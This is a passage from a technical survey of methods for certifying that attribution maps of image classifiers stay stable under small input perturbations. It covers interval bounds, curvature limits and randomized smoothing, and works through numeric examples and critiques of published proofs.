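and the box is $[1,2]\times[0,1]$. Its farthest corner from the original gradient $(2,0)$ is $(1,1)$, at a distance of $\sqrt2$, which is exactly the worst-case change. But the box also contains $(2,1)$ and $(1,0)$, which never occur. The gradient $(2,1)$ would need $s=1$ for the first pixel and $s=0$ for the second, and the box does not record that both entries depend on the same $s$.

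The bound also covers regions that random draws miss. Adding $99\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2-x_1)$ to the score raises the interval bound from 1.41 to 141 but does not change the results for draws outside the corner. Both bounds are exact.

The interval calculation is not always exact. The function $\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2) - \mathrm{relu}(x_2-x_1)$ equals $x_1-x_2$, so its gradient is always $(1,-1)$. At radius 0.2 both ReLUs are undecided, and the interval calculation allows both to be on, or both off. It gives the box $[0,2]\times[-2,0]$ and a largest change of $\sqrt2$, although the true change is zero. Splitting the undecided ReLUs into cases, as branch and bound does, would remove this error.

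### Multiplying two ranges of matrices

Wicker and colleagues also cover attackers who alter the network's weights. The weights then have ranges too, and the calculation has to multiply one uncertain matrix by another. Let $A$ have centre $A_\mu$ and half-width $A_r$, and $B$ have centre $B_\mu$ and half-width $B_r$. Their lemma is that, for every $A$ and $B$ in these ranges and for every entry of the product,

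$$|AB - A_\mu B_\mu| \;\le\; |A_\mu|\,B_r + A_r\,|B_\mu| + A_r B_r .$$

This follows from writing each of $A$ and $B$ as its centre plus a deviation and expanding the product. The three terms on the right bound the three products that contain a deviation. When the weights are fixed, $A_r$ is zero and only $|A_\mu|B_r$ remains, which is the ordinary interval rule.

The lemma's range is always valid but sometimes loose. For example, two numbers between 1 and 3 have a product between 1 and 9, but the lemma gives −1 to 9. The lemma is exact when one range is centred on zero and the other is not, although the paper's appendix describes this as the only case where it is not exact. For one number between −1 and 1 and another between 1 and 3, the lemma and direct calculation both give −3 to 3. Taking the smallest and largest of the four end-point products gives the exact range for single numbers,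 but Wicker and colleagues preferred the lemma for training because software can differentiate it more easily.

They estimate that computing the verified bound takes about as much computation as four forward passes. With fixed weights, each layer needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one for the centres and one for the half-widths each time. An ordinary forward pass needs only one per layer. Each random sample requires a gradient map, which takes a forward and a backward pass, so the verified bound takes about as much computation as two random samples.

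### Testing the box against a threshold

To rule out an untargeted attack at a threshold $\tau$, the verifier takes the end of each pixel's range that is farther from the original gradient. Together, these ends give the worst corner. If its mean squared error is below $\tau$, no attack in the ball can succeed. In the two-pixel network, the worst corner is $(1,1)$ and its error is 1, so the test certifies the map for any threshold above 1.

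For a targeted attack, the verifier instead finds the point in the box closest to the attacker's target. For each component, it uses the target's value if that lies within the range, and the nearer end of the range otherwise. If the target is $(1,0)$, which lies inside the box, the closest distance is zero and certification fails at every threshold. Yet the two gradients that actually occur, $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$, both have a mean squared error of 0.5 from the target, so no attack could succeed at a threshold of 0.4. Certification fails at that threshold because of the extra points in the box, which did not affect the untargeted test.

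Cosine similarity is harder to bound because the map appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Using the smallest dot product in the box with the greatest length gives a valid lower bound, provided that dot product is positive. For the two-pixel network, this bound is $2/(2\sqrt5) = 0.45$, while the true minimum is 0.71. The appendix by Wicker and colleagues uses the smallest dot product with the smallest length, which would give 1 here and wrongly certify that the map's direction never changes.

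All these tests cover the whole ball, including images that the classifier labels differently from the original. The bound therefore also holds if the definition counts only images that keep the original label, though it may then be looser than necessary.

### Certified maps and maps that survived an attack

Wicker and colleagues tested small networks on images of 28 by 28 pixels. They used a fully connected network and a convolutional one for the MNIST digits, and the same convolutional design for two medical datasets, DermaMNIST (colour photographs of skin conditions) and PneumoniaMNIST (grey chest X-rays). The attacker tried to move the explanation into a corner of the image. Each of the twenty target maps had a five-by-five block of ones near a corner and zeros elsewhere, and the threshold was a mean squared error of 0.04.

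They report two figures for each network. Attack robustness is the share of test images on which a gradient-based attack fails to reach the target. Certified robustness is the share on which the box proves that no attack can reach it. The true share of robust images lies between the two.

The tests on medical images used a radius of 0.025, or about 6/255. The ordinarily trained PneumoniaMNIST network had high attack robustness, but the box certified almost none of its maps. The high attack robustness shows only that this attack, at this radius, rarely moved the map to these targets. A better attack may exist. The missing certificates don't show that the network is weak, because the box may contain many gradients that no image produces. It would therefore be wrong to report the network as either "robust" or "0% robust".

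After training to shrink the box, the same architecture had a substantial share of certified maps, and its accuracy was 3% lower. The training made it possible to prove robustness for those maps, but it may have added little robustness against these targets, since the ordinary network might already have been robust.

The threshold of 0.04 makes sense only if the maps are rescaled first or each target has blocks in several corners. Otherwise, if a target contains a single five-by-five block, a blank map has a mean squared error of only $25/784 = 0.032$ from it and would count as a successful attack.

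For untargeted attacks on MNIST, Wicker and colleagues divided the length of the worst corner by the length of the original gradient, and chose a threshold of 2.0 by looking at examples. This ratio compares only the lengths of the gradients, so a map with every sign reversed has a ratio of 1 and passes, as does the jump from $(2,0)$ to $(1,1)$, with a ratio of 0.71. A result below 2.0 limits how much larger the gradient can become, but doesn't show that the highlighted pixels stay the same.

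### Training that shrinks the box

The ranges are differentiable in the weights, so training can reduce them. Gradient certification training adds their total width to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \alpha \sum_i \left(d_i^{\,\text{upper}} - d_i^{\,\text{lower}}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the total width reaches zero, the gradient is the same everywhere in the training ball, so the network is linear there. Wicker and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with two crescent-shaped groups of points in a plane. As the penalty grows, the curved boundary between the groups straightens until the classifier is linear everywhere.

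This explains why classifiers with certifiable maps are less accurate. A classifier needs to bend its boundary to separate complicated classes, and the penalty discourages bending. ReLU networks also lose accuracy for another reason. A unit's slope range changes only when the unit becomes decided or undecided, so a small change in the weights usually doesn't affect it. The penalty's gradient therefore doesn't push units away from their switching points, and gradient descent narrows the box mainly by shrinking the weights on paths through undecided units.

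On MNIST, accuracy fell by about 2% for every 0.01 added to the training radius, but the fully connected networks had certified maps even at a radius of 1.0. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that radius covers every possible image, and no image could move these networks' explanations into a corner. This property is probably easy to train for, because MNIST corners are almost always black and a digit classifier needs little weight there.

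The training radius for the medical datasets was 0.01. Accuracy fell by 3% on PneumoniaMNIST and 5% on DermaMNIST. On BloodMNIST, which contains colour images of blood cells, the certified share rose from 0% to 73%, but accuracy fell by 20%. Wicker and colleagues suggest that better settings could reduce this drop.

Other penalties made networks harder to attack but produced far fewer certificates. On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues had to lower the test radius to 0.0125 before these alternatives certified enough maps to tell them apart. The best alternative penalised the size of the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy of each image. Training for certified predictions reduced the average width of a gradient range from 10.2 to 0.026 on 100 PneumoniaMNIST images, but they report that their own method's ranges were still two orders of magnitude narrower.

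The method has not been scaled to the large networks that people usually explain. Wicker and colleagues applied it to convolutional networks with more than half a million parameters. Their version does not handle pooling or batch normalisation, and for a network such as VGG-16 they expect the ranges to be too wide to certify anything. Exact solvers would give tighter ranges but take exponentially more time.

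A follow-up applies the idea to pixels that should not matter at all, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, use a mask $m$ that marks those pixels and penalise

$$\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon} \left\| m \odot \nabla f(x + m\odot\xi) \right\| .$$

They cannot compute this maximum exactly for a real network, so they train with three approximations: the largest value among random samples, the result of a gradient-based search, and an upper bound from a relaxation of the network. Only the upper bound is guaranteed not to fall below the true maximum, because sampling and search can miss it. They report using these approximations on models as large as ResNet-18, an image classifier.

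If the masked gradient never exceeds $\delta^\star$ in the ball, changing the masked pixels by a distance $\epsilon$ can move the score by at most $\delta^\star\epsilon$. Ghitu and colleagues add a second-order term to this limit, arguing that a bounded gradient implies a bounded Hessian. This is false in general. For example, the function $\sin(kx)/k$ has a slope of at most 1 but a second derivative as large as $k$. Their limit still holds because the first term alone is enough.

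### Newer training methods without certificates

Work from 2026 reports more stable maps on larger networks, but the evidence comes from searches and random noise. Mehrpanah and colleagues propose a larger learning rate, which tends to lead to solutions with less curvature. It also helped a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on the same ten-class dataset as their ResNet-50. The largest change found fell from 0.11 to 0.07, and accuracy rose from 67% to 73%.

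They support this with a theorem about the average curvature over the random course of training. The theorem assumes, among other things, that training has nearly converged. It is not a certificate for any particular network, so a single trained network could still have a sharp bend near an image.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combined adversarial training with a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. They measured how similar the saliency maps were before and after adding Gaussian noise to the image. Adversarial training increased this similarity, and the blurring increased it further.

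They also compared the change in the map with the change in the class scores, using a measure called relative output stability, where lower is better. For gradient maps on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, it was 11.0 with ordinary training, 13.1 with adversarial training and 11.8 with the blurring layer added. On all three datasets, blurring recovered some of the lost stability, but the ordinary network remained the best by this measure.

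The methods differ both in their effect on accuracy and in the kind of evidence they provide:

| Training method | Images | Accuracy | Evidence for stable maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient certification (Wicker and colleagues) | PneumoniaMNIST | 3% lower | Verified bound |
| | DermaMNIST | 5% lower | Verified bound |
| | BloodMNIST | 20% lower | Verified bound |
| Larger learning rate (Mehrpanah and colleagues) | Imagenette, ResNet-50 | 77% to 83% | Gradient-based search |
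| | Imagenette, ViT-B/16 | 67% to 73% | Gradient-based search |
| Adversarial training with blurring (Bhusal and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 90.9% to 80.8% | Random noise |
| | Imagenette | 96.3% to 66.6% | Random noise |

The datasets and networks differ too much for these rows to isolate the effect of certification on accuracy, but they show that methods without certificates can also lose accuracy. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) likewise notes that training-based defences lack theoretical guarantees, and obtains its own guarantee by adding random noise.

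The robustness of an explanation map has to be measured directly, because robust predictions don't guarantee it. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 networks with increasing protection against misclassification. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 35%, and the final distance between the attacked map and the attacker's target rose by 87%. But the maps also started farther from the target. The attack closed 40% of the initial distance on the unprotected network and 38% on the most protected one, so most of the apparent improvement came from the starting point. They then designed a training method that made explanations easier to manipulate while leaving the robustness of predictions unchanged.

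### Limits from curvature

A formula can sometimes limit the change in the map without any ranges. For a model with one layer, $f(x) = H(w^\top x)$, Bhusal and colleagues derive

$$\|h(x') - h(x)\| \;\le\; \sup_z |H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\| .$$

The constants are the length of the weight vector and the largest second derivative of the activation function. For softplus, the largest second derivative is $\beta/4$, which grows without limit as softplus approaches ReLU.

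For deeper softplus networks, the theorem by Dombrowski and colleagues limits the change in the normalised gradient to $\beta C$ times the distance along a surface of equal score. Their proof gives the constant as

$$C = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\; \prod_{l>m}\|W^{(l)}\|_F \prod_{l\le m}\|W^{(l)}\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|W^{(l)}\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights in layer $l$ and $c$ is a lower limit on the length of the gradient in the neighbourhood. The weights are known, but $c$ needs a proof of its own, and so does the distance along the surface.

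The constant is very loose. In a softplus version of the two-pixel network, the formula limits the Hessian's norm to $5.7\beta$, but the norm's largest value in the square is about $0.5\beta$. Dividing the formula's limit by the smallest gradient length, about 1.4, limits the difference between two maps of length one to about $4\beta$ times the distance. Such maps can't differ by more than 2 anyway, so at a distance of 0.2 the theorem gives no tighter limit once $\beta$ reaches 2.5. Dombrowski and colleagues used $\beta$ values from 10 to 100 to approximate ReLU in most of their attacks.

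The constant grows rapidly with depth. For seven layers of 250 units with a common weight initialization, each $\|W^{(l)}\|_F$ is about 22 and the sum is about $8\times10^{18}$, which is too large for the theorem to give a useful bound.

Training can lower the curvature directly. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) makes $\beta$ a learned parameter and penalises large values. Ordinary softplus outputs a positive number even when its input is zero, and this offset grows without limit as layers are added, so the paper corrects softplus to prevent the growth.

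### Limits from the Hessian at one image

Wang and Kong, in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, avoid the product over layers by using the curvature at the image itself. Let $H$ be the matrix of derivatives of the map with respect to the pixels, which for a plain gradient map is the Hessian of the score. In an $\ell_2$ ball, their limit on the change is

$$\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|_2 \le \xi_{max}\,\epsilon ,$$

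where $\xi_{max}$ is the largest singular value of $H$, the most that $H$ can stretch any vector. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball they use $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}|P_{ij}|}$ with $P = HH^\top$.

Both formulas assume that the map changes linearly throughout the ball, so they give estimates, not verified bounds. Wang and Kong replace ReLU with softplus because the Hessian of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere, but the linearity assumption can still fail. In the two-pixel network with $\beta = 10$, an $\ell_2$ ball that just reaches the corner $(0.3, 0.4)$ has a radius of 0.28. The formula limits the change in the map to 0.26, but the map changes by 0.97 at that corner.

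The tests of the formulas used more than ten million attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, all trained to be robust in some way. In the $\ell_2$ experiments that excluded changes of label, up to 6.2% of attacked maps fell outside the limit, and the average limit was between 1.1 and 10.6 times the average change. In the corresponding $\ell_\infty$ experiments, no map fell outside the limit, and the ratio ranged from 1.4 to 4.8. The $\ell_2$ attacks were designed to change predictions, not explanations, so the worst-case changes may be considerably larger than those observed.

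Wang and Kong correct the $\ell_2$ limit by measuring the actual change after one full step in the direction $v$ that $H$ stretches most, and raising the limit if the change exceeds it. After this correction, none of the attacked maps fell outside the limit. But the sign of $v$ is arbitrary. In the two-pixel example, stepping towards the corner raises the limit to the correct 0.97, while stepping the opposite way leaves it at 0.26. Checking both directions would fix this example, but it wouldn't prove that the limit holds for the rest of the ball.

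### Limits for masking methods

Masking methods use the classifier's outputs and not its gradients, so their maps can have a finite limit even for ReLU networks. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, assume that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the $\ell_2$ distance between two images. This number $L$ is the network's global Lipschitz constant. If the method replaces hidden features with fixed values, such as black pixels, then

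$$\|h(x)-h(x')\|_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d}\;L\;\|x-x'\|_2$$

for occlusion and Shapley values with $d$ features. For RISE the factor is $\sqrt d$.

The proof uses the fact that the output for each masked image changes by at most $L\|x-x'\|_2$ when the visible features change. An occlusion score or Shapley value is a difference between two such outputs, or an average of such differences, so it changes by at most twice as much. Combining $d$ scores in an $\ell_2$ norm multiplies the bound by $\sqrt d$.

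In the two-pixel network, $L$ is 2 and the square's corners are 0.28 from the centre, so the limit is 1.6. With black as the replacement value, the Shapley values at the original image are 0.9 and 0.1. They change most at $(0.7, 0)$, where they are 1.4 and 0. This is a distance of 0.51 from the original values, so the limit is about three times the true worst case.

The theorem's limit is rarely useful for photographs. If the output is a probability, every occlusion score or Shapley value lies between −1 and 1, so the map can never change by more than $2\sqrt d$. The theorem's limit is smaller than this only when $L\|x-x'\|_2$ is below 1. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 12, so $L$ would have to be below 0.08. Lin and colleagues note that determining $L$ takes a lot of computation for realistic networks.

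For methods that fill hidden features with values that are plausible given the visible ones, the factor $L$ becomes $L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest possible output and $M$ bounds how quickly the distribution of plausible values can change. Lin and colleagues tested the theorem on a logistic regression with four features, where they could calculate the constants. The bounds held but exceeded the observed changes. When two features were identical, the formula for $M$ gave infinity, which made the bound useless, although the observed changes remained finite. Lin and colleagues describe the bounds as "in many cases overly conservative".

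The theorem also assumes exact scores and a fixed division of the image into features. It therefore doesn't cover the superpixel version of LIME, in which a perturbation can change the superpixel boundaries.

Even a loose formula can be useful for deciding how to train. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, encourages a smaller $L$. Lin and colleagues found that it reduced how much masking-based maps changed under random perturbations, on networks up to the size of ResNet-50. Accuracy barely changed on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but strong weight decay lowered it on Imagenette.

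## Certifying a smoothed attribution map by sampling

Interval bounds become too wide on networks the size of VGG-16, and a sampled maximum gives no upper bound. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by replacing an image's attribution map with the average of the maps for many noisy copies of that image. This average can change only slowly as the image changes, so samples drawn around the original image are enough to give this average a probabilistic certificate, a guarantee that covers every image in the ball and holds with a stated confidence.

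### Why an average moves slowly

Let $h$ be one entry of an attribution map, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its smoothed version is

$$\bar h(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,h(x+\varepsilon)\,], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel value. SmoothGrad estimates an average of this kind. By extending an earlier result about classifiers, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, proved that for every $h$ between 0 and 1, however jagged,

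$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h(x)) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right) \le \bar h(x+\delta) \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h(x)) + \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For instance, if the average is 0.9 and the image moves by half of $\sigma$, the new average is at least 0.78. The limit exists because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap so heavily that most copies of the shifted image could also be copies of the original.

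The only unknown in the formula is $\bar h(x)$, an average at a single image. The error from estimating it by sampling depends on the number of samples, not the number of pixels. Missing a small region also matters much less for an average than for a maximum. For example, the corner of the two-pixel network where the gradient jumps receives 1/32 of the draws, so it can contribute at most 1/32 to an average of scores between 0 and 1.

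This argument holds only if the scores are bounded, because the average of a raw gradient grows with the size of any jump in the gradient. Certified methods therefore rescale the map for each noisy copy of the image or keep only the ranking of its pixels.

### The theorem for classifiers

The earlier result comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, who smoothed predictions instead of maps. Their smoothed classifier returns the class that the original classifier gives to the largest share of noisy copies. If class $A$ receives a share of at least $p_A$ and every other class at most $p_B$, the smoothed prediction is $A$ for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

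$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The proof shows that, among classifiers with these shares, one with a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ loses votes for $A$ fastest as the image moves by $\delta$. Its share of votes for $A$ falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. With two classes, $A$ keeps its majority until this share reaches one half, at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Because such a classifier exists, the shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. The theorem assumes nothing about the network, which may even give random answers.

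Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so it is estimated from samples, and the certificate therefore has a confidence level. Cohen and colleagues first guess the winning class from 100 noisy copies. They then classify 100,000 fresh copies, compute a lower limit for $p_A$ that is correct with 99.9% confidence, and set $p_B = 1 - p_A$. If the lower limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky set of samples makes the lower limit too high. It doesn't mean that 0.1% of the ball may contain exceptions, as it would for a sampled maximum.

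The number of samples also limits the radius. If all $n$ copies agree, the lower limit at this confidence is $0.001^{1/n}$, so the certified radius is at most $1.5\sigma$ with 100 copies and $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000.

The two-pixel network illustrates the calculation for an explanation. The first pixel has the higher gradient wherever $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, as it does at the image $(0.5, 0.2)$. With $\sigma = 0.15$, this is true of 92.1% of noisy copies, which gives a radius of $0.15 \times 1.414 = 0.21$. This equals the distance to the line $x_1 = x_2$ because the boundary is straight. If 92 of 100 sampled copies agree, the lower limit on the share is about 0.80 and the certified radius is only 0.13. With 10,000 copies in the same proportion, the radius is 0.20.

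Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet images. With $\sigma = 0.25$, it classified 67% of test images correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, it classified 44% correctly, and 12% were both correct and certified at a radius of 3. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. These results are from 2019, but the certificates for explanations are still based on the radius formula.

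### Certified top-k overlap

Levine and colleagues used the slow movement of averages to certify how many of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels stay in the top $K$. For a perturbation of size $\rho$, pixel $i$ keeps a score at least as high as pixel $j$ if

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i(x)) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge \bar h_j(x).$$

The factor of 2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. For example, with $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.03$, a pixel that scores 0.70 is sure to stay ahead of every pixel that scores 0.58 or less.

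The test certifies an overlap of at least $i$ pixels if the $i$-th highest score passes against the $(2K-i)$-th highest. For example, suppose $K = 100$, $i = 80$, and the 80th highest score is far enough above the 120th to pass. If fewer than 80 of the original top 100 pixels stayed in the top 100, at least 21 pixels would join from outside, and at least one of them would have originally ranked 121st or lower. But the original top 80 would all still score at least as high as that pixel, so they would be in the top 100 too, which contradicts the assumption that fewer than 80 stayed.

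The estimated scores need a further allowance $c$ for sampling error, and the test subtracts it twice. For all $n$ entries of the map to be within $c$ of their true averages with probability $p$, after $q$ samples,

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2n/(1-p)\big)}{2q}} .$$

For an ImageNet photograph ($n = 150{,}528$) at 95% confidence, SmoothGrad's usual 50 samples give $c = 0.395$. That is enough to certify almost nothing, because two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 samples, which reduces $c$ to 0.031.

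Even then, ordinary SmoothGrad maps, with absolute gradients scaled to a maximum of 1, had certificates too small to be useful. Capping the top 1% of values was enough to make the certificates useful, so a few very large gradients probably push the other scores towards zero. Levine and colleagues' main solution, Sparsified SmoothGrad, goes further by setting the highest-scoring fraction of entries in each noisy copy's map to 1 and the rest to 0, then averaging the maps. A pixel's final score is the share of copies in which it ranked near the top. On 64 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, this gave substantial certified overlaps at a radius of 0.03.

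As with interval bounds, a small certificate doesn't show that a map is fragile. A version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients had a largest certified overlap of 0.023% on ImageNet, but in attacks on a CIFAR-10 network it was about as robust as a slightly relaxed version of the sparsified method. The certificates were also loose for the large perturbations used in those attacks.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, aimed to tighten the bound and extend it to norms other than $\ell_2$. Their method scores each pixel by its rank in the attribution map of each noisy copy, using a smooth scale instead of 0 or 1, and averages the scores. Rényi divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and computing maps from the noisy images cannot increase it. So if the noisy copies of two images have similar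 distributions, their average rank scores must also be similar.

They tested this on photographs from the VOC2007 dataset with VGG-16, 50 noisy copies and noise of 0.1:

| Largest change to any pixel value | Overlap measured under attack | Overlap according to the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 67.4% | 67.2% |
| 0.03 | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| 0.04 | 62.8% | 27.1% |

The $\ell_\infty$ proof behind the last column has a gap. It calculates the divergence for one pixel value and applies the result to the whole image, but the divergences of independent values add up. This causes no problem for Gaussian noise and an $\ell_2$ ball, because the squared changes add up to the squared $\ell_2$ norm. In an $\ell_\infty$ ball, every value can change by the full amount at once, so the total can reach the single-value figure times the number of values. The proof enlarges the perturbation by a factor of $e$ to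 allow for this norm, but for a change of 0.03 that raises the figure only about 16 times, which is too little for a photograph with tens of thousands of values.

The measured overlaps can't confirm the theory either, because Liu and colleagues tested the smoothed map on images perturbed to attack the plain gradient map. An attack designed for the smoothed map might do more damage. Their comparison with Sparsified SmoothGrad is still informative about small sample sizes. With 15 noisy copies, 60.8% of the top pixels remained in the top set under their method, compared with 47.7% under Sparsified SmoothGrad.

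The noise can be uniform instead of Gaussian, as in Wang and Kong's 2024 certificate for $\ell_2$ perturbations. If the noise is uniform over a ball, moving the image moves the ball, and an average of scores between 0 and 1 can change by at most the fraction of the original ball's volume that lies outside the moved ball.

### One certificate per pixel

A certified overlap of 60% doesn't identify which 60% of the pixels will stay. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (published at ICML 2025) gives each pixel its own certificate, by treating the map as a segmentation of the image into important and unimportant pixels. The procedure has four steps:

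1. Add Gaussian noise to $n$ copies of the image and compute an attribution map for each.
2. In each map, mark the top $K$% of pixels as 1 and the rest as 0.
3. For each pixel, count the votes for 1 and for 0.
4. If a statistical test shows that the true share of one side exceeds a threshold $\tau$, certify the pixel as important or unimportant. Otherwise, abstain.

Every certified pixel has the same radius, $R = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. The standard settings are noise of $\sigma = 0.15$, a threshold of $\tau = 0.75$, 100 copies and 99.9% confidence, so $R = 0.15 \times 0.674 = 0.10$.

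The method treats the attribution program as a black box, so it works with ReLU networks, random masks and superpixels that shift with the image. Generating the maps takes the most computation. RISE used 6,000 masks per map here, so 100 noisy copies of one image require 600,000 runs of the classifier.

Showing with 99.9% confidence that one pixel's true share of the votes exceeds 0.75 takes at least 89 of the 100 votes. A photograph of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels. For all their certificates to be correct at once with that confidence, the simplest correction divides the allowed error by the number of pixels, which raises the requirement to 96 votes. With 10,000 copies, about 77% of the votes would be enough. Many abstentions at 100 copies may therefore reflect too few samples rather than unstable pixels.

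The same arithmetic explains why certification rates fell to zero for every method at a threshold of 0.95. A pixel with a true share of exactly 0.95 would receive all 100 votes 0.6% of the time, so even a unanimous vote is not enough to conclude with 99.9% confidence that the share is above 0.95.

The paper's theorem is slightly too strong in stating that a certified pixel keeps its certified class throughout the ball. A share just above 0.75 at the original image can fall to just above 0.5 near the edge of the ball. The majority class stays the same, so a pixel certified as important cannot become certified as unimportant, but the procedure may abstain on it. Guaranteeing a share above 0.75 everywhere in the ball would require a share above 0.91 at the original image. Cohen and colleagues describe the same weakness in smoothed classifiers, where an attacker can force many abstentions without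 changing the answer.

A similar vote works for explanations that are not pixel maps. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the neurons or connections that a network uses to recognise a concept such as "crocodile". The method repeatedly drops random images from the set of examples and certifies the components that are consistently included or excluded. The guarantee covers adding, removing or swapping a limited number of example images, but not changing an image's pixels.

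### Results for twelve attribution methods

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations* compares 12 attribution methods on ResNet-18, ResNet-152, Wide ResNet-50-2 and VGG-11, and 10 of them on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It uses 100 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 had classified with high confidence, so the results may be better than they would be for a random sample.

Among maps computed at the input layer, those from RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers, had the largest shares of certified pixels. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input had almost none. Maps computed at the last spatial layer and enlarged to image size were generally more stable, because their coarse regions shift less under noise. RISE also did well on the transformer, where Grad-CAM and similar methods did poorly.

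The paper tested whether the certified pixels were in the right place by combining four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and computing the map for one of those classes. The score is the share of certified important pixels in the correct photograph, so random placement would give about 25%. At the last layer of the convolutional networks, plain gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant that passes back only positive gradients, were among the methods with the most certified pixels, but their localisation was no better than random. Max-pooling made their maps at that layer almost constant grid patterns, whatever the picture showed.

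Deleting pixels didn't expose this problem. When the researchers removed the pixels that these two methods certified as important, ResNet-18's confidence in the correct class fell steeply. They attribute the drop to the grid pattern, because removing it probably disrupts the picture even though it doesn't mark the relevant areas.

The localisation score ignores abstentions, so a map that certifies only a few dozen pixels can still have an excellent score. At the input layer of ResNet-18, for example, plain gradients had the best localisation score at the standard radius, although almost all of their pixels were abstentions.

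The share of certified pixels can be misleading because it counts pixels certified as unimportant as well as those certified as important. Suppose a map is pure noise and $K$ is 10. Each pixel then falls outside the top 10% in 90% of copies, which is above the threshold of 0.75. With enough samples, the procedure would certify 100% of the pixels, all as unimportant. A useful report therefore gives separate shares for pixels certified as important, certified as unimportant and left undecided.

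### How small the certified radius is

The certified radius of 0.10 is an $\ell_2$ radius and covers far smaller changes than the $\ell_\infty$ radii of 0.02 to 0.1 in earlier experiments. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest step in an ordinary image file is 1/255. Changing each of a photograph's 150,528 colour values by that amount gives an $\ell_2$ distance of $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255 = 1.52$, which is 15 times the certified radius.

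| $\ell_2$ radius | Where it comes from | Colour values that can all change by 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Levine and colleagues, top-$K$ overlap | 58 |
| 0.10 | *Pixel-level Certified Explanations* | 650 |
| 0.5 | Cohen and colleagues, predictions | 16,256 |
| 1.0 | Cohen and colleagues, predictions | 65,025 |
| 1.52 | Smallest step in every colour value | 150,528 |

Cohen and colleagues added noise before standardising the colour channels, so their radii are on the scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues also state that scale. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations* does not specify the pixel scale or whether the noise comes before or after standardisation. ImageNet networks usually divide each channel by about 0.225. If the noise came after standardisation, a radius of 0.10 would be 0.0225 on the original scale, and changing every colour value by the smallest possible step would be a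 perturbation 67 times as large as the radius. Anyone who reuses the method should check the code for this before quoting a radius.

On either scale, the certificate doesn't cover the attacks that first made explanations look fragile. Ghorbani and colleagues' perturbations of 8 units per value probably have lengths of up to about 12. Higher resolution doesn't help. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's height and width can double the certified radius, since the image stays recognisable under more noise, but the length of a one-unit change in every value also doubles.

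More noise or a higher voting threshold would increase the radius. With a threshold of 0.75, a radius of 1.52 would require noise with a standard deviation of 2.3, more than twice the full range from black to white. A threshold of 0.99 would lower the required standard deviation to 0.65, but certifying all the pixels of a photograph at once would then take at least 1,765 noisy copies, even if every copy agreed.

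### What smoothing changes

The certificate applies to the smoothed map, not to the plain map the user would otherwise have computed. In the two-pixel network at the image $(0.5, 0.49)$, the plain gradient clearly ranks the first pixel higher, but with noise of 0.15 only 52% of noisy copies give that ranking, so the vote would end in an abstention. Conversely, a sharp bend in the network can change the plain map at a nearby image but be too narrow to affect the smoothed one. A user who wants the guarantee therefore has to use the smoothed map in place of the plain one.

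The map computed for a perturbed image is also an estimate, but Levine and colleagues' theorem compares the sampled map of the original image with the exact average for the perturbed one. Someone who samples both maps needs to allow for sampling error in both.

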